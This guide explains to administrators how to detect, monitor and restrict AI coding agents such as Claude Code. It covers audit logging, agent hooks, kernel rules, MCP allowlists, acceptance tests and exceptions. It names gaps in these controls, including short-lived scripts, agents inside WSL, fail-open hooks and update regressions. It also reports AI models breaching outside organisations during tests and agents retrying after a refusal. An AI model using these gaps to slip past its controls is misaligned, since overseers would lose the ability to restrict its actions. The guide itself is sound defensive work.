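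The open-source tool Agent Detector scans a Windows computer every hour. Its catalogue lists 39 AI tools and has 184 entries for AI service addresses. To find agents without a product name, it looks for a process that is connected to one of these services and has started a shell. It shows the user a notice with the company's policy, which the user has to acknowledge, but it does not block anything.

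Canale and Soulis tested the tool on 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, such as a package installation, and ran the whole test five times. The table counts a program as flagged if the tool flagged it in most runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
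| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates how well the tool detects agents. Two of the agents appeared in only three of the five runs, and Canale and Soulis had corrected the tool after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. Each scan took place within seconds of the agent's start. Many AI services share their network addresses with other sites, so the tool needs the computer's record of recent name lookups to identify them. In a longer test, it lost the ability to identify such a connection within five minutes, even though the agent was still connected. In 15 of 40 scans, it found an agent that connected only now and then. It missed agents that ran for five seconds, agents inside WSL, and an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

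An hourly Agent Detector scan is good at finding installed products but poor at finding short scripts. Each scan takes about 154 milliseconds. On Linux, where Agent Detector does not run, an administrator can search home directories for files such as `~/.claude.json`, `~/.codex/config.toml` and `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, and use audit records of program starts and connections to find the scripts.

The list should also include the settings that each agent reads. Managed settings for Claude Code apply only to Claude Code, as Anthropic points out, so a developer who calls the same model from another tool is not subject to them. Even Claude Code doesn't read every policy in every kind of session:

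| Where Claude Code runs | Can use settings from the claude.ai console | Can use managed settings on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, editor extension or the desktop app's Code tab | Yes, with an eligible login | Yes |
| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Cowork, the desktop app's general-purpose agent, on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's machines | No | No |
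| Automated job that uses an API key from the Claude Console | No, because the key belongs to a separate organisation | Yes |

If a harness reads none of the organisation's settings, the organisation can either configure it separately, cover it with kernel rules, or prohibit it.

### Recording first, then replaying the rules

Canale and Soulis recommend starting with a silent phase to measure false alarms before the controls interrupt anyone's work, and to give the organisation time to complete its list of approved tools. Recording during this phase may also need preparation. In France, for example, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing a means of monitoring them.

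Most of the controls can record a violation without refusing the action:

| Control | How to record only |
|---|---|
| Agent hook | Log the verdict that the policy would give, and print nothing; in Prempti, use monitor mode |
| MCP allowlist | Compare the draft list with the server names in Claude Code's usage data |
| Kernel rule for a file or address | Use an audit rule, or Tetragon's `Post` action |
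| Ordering rule | Use ActPlane's `notify`, although its messages may change what the agent does next |

After a few weeks of recording, the administrator runs the proposed rules over the records and groups the calls they would have refused by rule and command. Someone who knows the project then marks each group as correctly or wrongly refused. Enforcement will probably produce more refusals than this test does, because the recorded agents were never refused, and an agent that is refused may repeat the call or try several alternatives.

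### The burden of wrongful refusals

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 developers each give an agent 20 tasks a day, and that each task takes 30 tool calls. The policy must then check 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 calls a day. If it wrongly refuses a share *p* of them, and the errors are independent, the chance that a task has at least one wrongful refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. Suppose also that each wrongful refusal takes six minutes of a developer's time.

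| Wrongful refusals per call | Refusals per day | Tasks affected | Developers' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 | 0.3% | 18 minutes |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3% | 3 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 26% | 30 hours |

An error rate of 1% would interrupt a quarter of all tasks. Even at 0.1%, developers would see 150 wrongful refusals in a five-day week. If the rule also stopped one harmful action that week, fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be correct, and developers would soon ask for exceptions without reading the reasons for the refusals. ActPlane wrongly intervened in nearly a quarter of compliant traces, but that figure can't be used as *p* here because it is a rate per trace and the traces were deliberately difficult.

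A replay can show whether a rule is accurate enough. If the rule wrongly refuses none of *n* harmless calls, its true rate of wrongful refusals is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below about 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 harmless calls, which is one day of recording in this example. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one bad rule can refuse the same build command on every machine, so several weeks of varied work are better evidence than one busy day.

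*Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes an error of this kind. Version 2.1.259, released on 2 September 2026, applied rules that block file reads to more shell command arguments. In a project with the rule `Read(./**/build/**)`, Claude Code then refused to run `npm run build`, even though `build` there is a script name. Anthropic reversed the change the next day.

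Unattended jobs need their own estimate. Ishikawa also describes a new option for them, `--permission-prompts none`, which denies anything that would normally require a prompt. With this option, a rule that would otherwise require only one click from a developer can stop a scheduled job.

### Assigning rules to controls

Each rule needs a control that the agent cannot change and that receives the information the rule depends on. For example, whether a permission rule against `curl` works depends on how the model writes the command. For network rules, Anthropic recommends the sandbox's list of permitted domains, which does not depend on the command's text.

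| Rule | What the decision depends on | Main control | What that control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load only the `docs` and `tickets` MCP servers | The server's definition | `managed-mcp.json` | Other harnesses need their own list |
| Never delete a ticket | The tool's name | Agent hook that permits only approved ticket tools | The ticket system should also issue a credential that can't delete |
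| Never open `/home/agent/.aws/credentials` | The path, whichever program opens it | BPF LSM | A copy of the key elsewhere needs its own rule |
| Connect only to listed destinations | The address of each connection | BPF LSM, or a proxy as the only route out | A permitted destination can still receive the wrong data |
| Run the tests before committing | The order of events | ActPlane | The code host should run the tests again before a merge |
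| Never use `eval` in `src` | The text of the finished file | A linter that the code host runs before a merge | The agent can run the code locally before the check |

JavaScript's `eval` runs text as code, so many projects forbid it. The kernel could keep it out by refusing all writes to `src`, but that would also block legitimate edits. An agent hook can run a linter after each edit to warn the model early, while the code host runs the same linter and makes the binding decision.

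The rules on credentials and ticket deletion are good candidates to enforce first because they cover few actions and violations are hard to undo. The network list usually needs a longer trial because package installations use many hosts.

### An acceptance test

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These breaches are a good reason to test a boundary instead of assuming that it holds.

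For each rule, the test below has one harmless action that the control must refuse and a similar one that must succeed. It runs on a machine with a fake key in the credentials file, a throwaway code repository, and a ticket project called `TEST`. The organisation also needs its own small server at an address not on the network list.

| Rule | Must be refused | Log line | Must succeed | Log line |
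|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Add a server with an invented address | `agent-exec` event for `claude mcp add`, with the error in the test's own log | Search tickets through `tickets` | Proxy entry for `search` |
| Ticket tools | Delete a dummy ticket in `TEST` | Decision log: `"verdict":"deny"` and the rule's name | Search `TEST` | `"verdict":"none"`, then a `PostToolUse` entry |
| Credentials | Run `cat` on the fake key | `agent-read` event with `success=no` | Run `cat` on `.aws/config` | `agent-exec` event for `cat` |
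| Network | Connect to the organisation's unlisted server | `agent-net` event with `exit=-1` | Fetch a package from the listed mirror | `agent-net` event with `exit=0` or `exit=-115` |
| Tests first | Edit a file in `src` and commit | ActPlane's report for `tests-before-commit` | Run `npm test` successfully and commit | `agent-exec` event for `git` with `success=yes` |
| No `eval` | Request a merge of a file that uses `eval` | Failed check that names the linter's rule | Request a merge of the file without it | Passed check |

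In the network row, the `exit` value matters more than the `success` field, which can be `no` both when a connection is still in progress (`exit=-115`) and when the kernel refuses it (normally `exit=-1`). The unlisted server's own log should contain no record of a connection.

The log line also shows which control blocked the action. If a tester asks the agent to read a key, the model itself may decline, leaving the kernel rule untested. A kernel rule is better tested by running the command directly from a shell inside the agent's process tree and under the agent's account. For an agent hook, the tester can send saved JSON to the policy program, then make one real call through the harness.

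When two controls enforce the same rule, a test can pass even if one of them is broken. If both a permission rule and an agent hook forbid ticket deletion, the tester has to disable each in turn on the test machine to check the other. Some controls leave no record of a refusal. If bubblewrap hides the credentials file, for example, `cat` reports only that the file does not exist, so the test has to check for that error.

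The MCP rule also has the two checks mentioned earlier, listing the servers and trying to add one. Anthropic explains how to read the results. If `claude mcp list` still shows users' own servers, Claude Code isn't reading `managed-mcp.json`, and the administrator should check its path and the permissions on the directories above it. If the file's servers are missing and the diagnostics mark the configuration as "failed to parse", the file contains an error. The attempt to add a server can use this command:

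```
claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp
```

It should fail with a message that the enterprise configuration "has exclusive control over MCP servers". Both checks cover only Claude Code on that machine.

### Restarts and broken parts

After the first round of tests, the tester restarts the machine and repeats them before changing anything. In Claude Code, `/status` should list `Enterprise managed settings (file)`, or whichever source the organisation uses. `auditctl -l` should list the audit rules, and `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` should still include `bpf`. A restart removes all eBPF programs, including pinned ones, so the monitor has to load them again before the agent starts. The credentials test should therefore run as soon as the agent can start.

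A new machine needs a separate test if its policy comes from Anthropic's servers, because on the first launch Claude Code has no stored copy of the settings and can open a session before they arrive. If the download fails, it continues without them. Setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code exit instead, but this works on the first launch only if an administrator has already put the setting on the device. With the setting on, nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's settings service is unreachable.

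The tester then breaks one part at a time:

| What the tester breaks | Result to require |
|---|---|
| The service behind the agent hook | Claude Code refuses the call, with `onFailure` set to `block` |
| auditd | Commands continue, and the log server raises an alert about the missing records |
| The eBPF monitor | The kernel still refuses to open the fake key |
| The MCP proxy | The ticket tools fail, and the harness does not reach the server by another route |
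| The connection to the log server | Entries wait on the machine and arrive later without gaps in their serial numbers |
| The connection to Anthropic's settings service | Claude Code warns the user and applies its stored policy, or exits if `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is set |
| The syntax of the managed settings file | Claude Code refuses to start and names the file |

The last result needs version 2.1.259 or later, according to Ishikawa. Earlier versions of Claude Code started without the settings they could not read. A file with valid syntax can still contain an invalid value, and the effect depends on the setting. Claude Code treats an invalid `allowedMcpServers` as an empty list, which blocks every server that needs an entry, but it drops an unusable `deniedMcpServers` with only a warning. `claude doctor` lists these errors.

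Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for writing a custom harness, need the same test. Their agent hooks can be functions inside the program, and if one of these functions fails, the action goes ahead by default. Anthropic added an `onFailure: "block"` option for these functions on 3 November 2026.

### Why an update calls for new tests

Suppose an organisation's `managed-mcp.json` defines two servers, `docs` and `payments`, and the allowlist contains only `docs` because most developers shouldn't use `payments`. The allowlist blocked `payments` until version 2.1.259, which exempted most servers in the file from the allowlist. After the update, `payments` loads the next time a developer starts the program, although the configuration hasn't changed.

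A test that checks that `payments` does not load would catch this on the first updated machine. Anthropic advises adding a denylist entry for the server before the update, or giving each group of developers its own `managed-mcp.json`. Version 2.1.305 changed the exemption again, so servers that use environment variables only in their `env` settings no longer need an allowlist entry either.

Claude Code versions 2.1.259 and 2.1.260 together contained 103 listed changes. Besides the build error, Ishikawa describes a fault that version 2.1.260 corrected. Claude Code had ignored file rules whose paths contained parentheses, so agents could write to folders that should have been read-only. An attempted write would have revealed this fault, which could not be found by reading the settings file.

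Anthropic's changelog has entries for seven days between 30 October and 10 November 2026, and several describe changes to permissions, agent hooks or the MCP denylist. With updates this frequent, an administrator can't review every change by hand, so the acceptance test should be a script. Two managed settings, `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion`, let an organisation hold its machines to a range of versions it has tested (Anthropic, 2026). A few pilot machines without the upper limit can run each new version first. If the script passes there, the administrator raises the limit for the other machines.

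Holding back updates also delays security fixes, so the pilot should take days, not months. An invalid version number in either setting has no effect, and an old session that is already open keeps running. The script should also be run again after kernel updates and policy changes.

### Exceptions

The controls will still wrongly block some actions, and some tasks need a forbidden action. For example, a developer may have to delete forty duplicate tickets. If official approval takes a week, people will look for a way around the controls.

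The person responsible for what the rule protects should decide, which in this case is the owner of the ticket system. Neither the developer who asks nor the agent should be able to grant the exception, and an administrator should install it where the agent's account can't write. A policy program behind an agent hook could read a record like this one:

```json
{"id":"EX-0142","rule":"ticket-tools","user":"mlopez","host":"dev-17",
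 "tool":"mcp__tickets__delete","arguments":{"project":"TEST"},
 "reason":"Remove duplicate test tickets",
 "granted_by":"ticket-system-owner",
 "expires":"2026-10-16T17:00:00Z"}
```

The exception covers one user, machine, tool and project. On each call, the program checks the expiry time against its clock and ignores the exception if it has expired, so nobody has to remember to remove it. The decision log should include the exception's number whenever the program applies the exception.

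Entries in Claude Code's MCP allowlist have no expiry date. The organisation can keep its exceptions in a separate list with expiry dates, and have its deployment tool rebuild the settings each day without the expired ones. Claude Code reloads a managed settings file when it changes, checks device-management policies every 30 minutes, and fetches settings from Anthropic's servers every hour, so an exception can remain in force slightly past its expiry date. A server that the organisation provides through `managedMcpServers` also stays connected until the end of a non-interactive run.

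The delivery method limits who can have an exception. Settings from the claude.ai console apply to everyone in the organisation. If the MCP allowlist comes from the console, a file on one developer's machine can't add a server to it, because Claude Code takes the whole list from the highest-ranked source even when it merges settings from both. An organisation that expects individual exceptions should deliver the allowlist through device management or files.

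An exception needs its own acceptance test. The deletion in `TEST` must succeed before the expiry time and fail after it, and a deletion in any other project must fail both before and after. A default term of a week or two is long enough for most tasks. If developers keep renewing the same exception, the rule is probably wrong and should go back to the recording stage.
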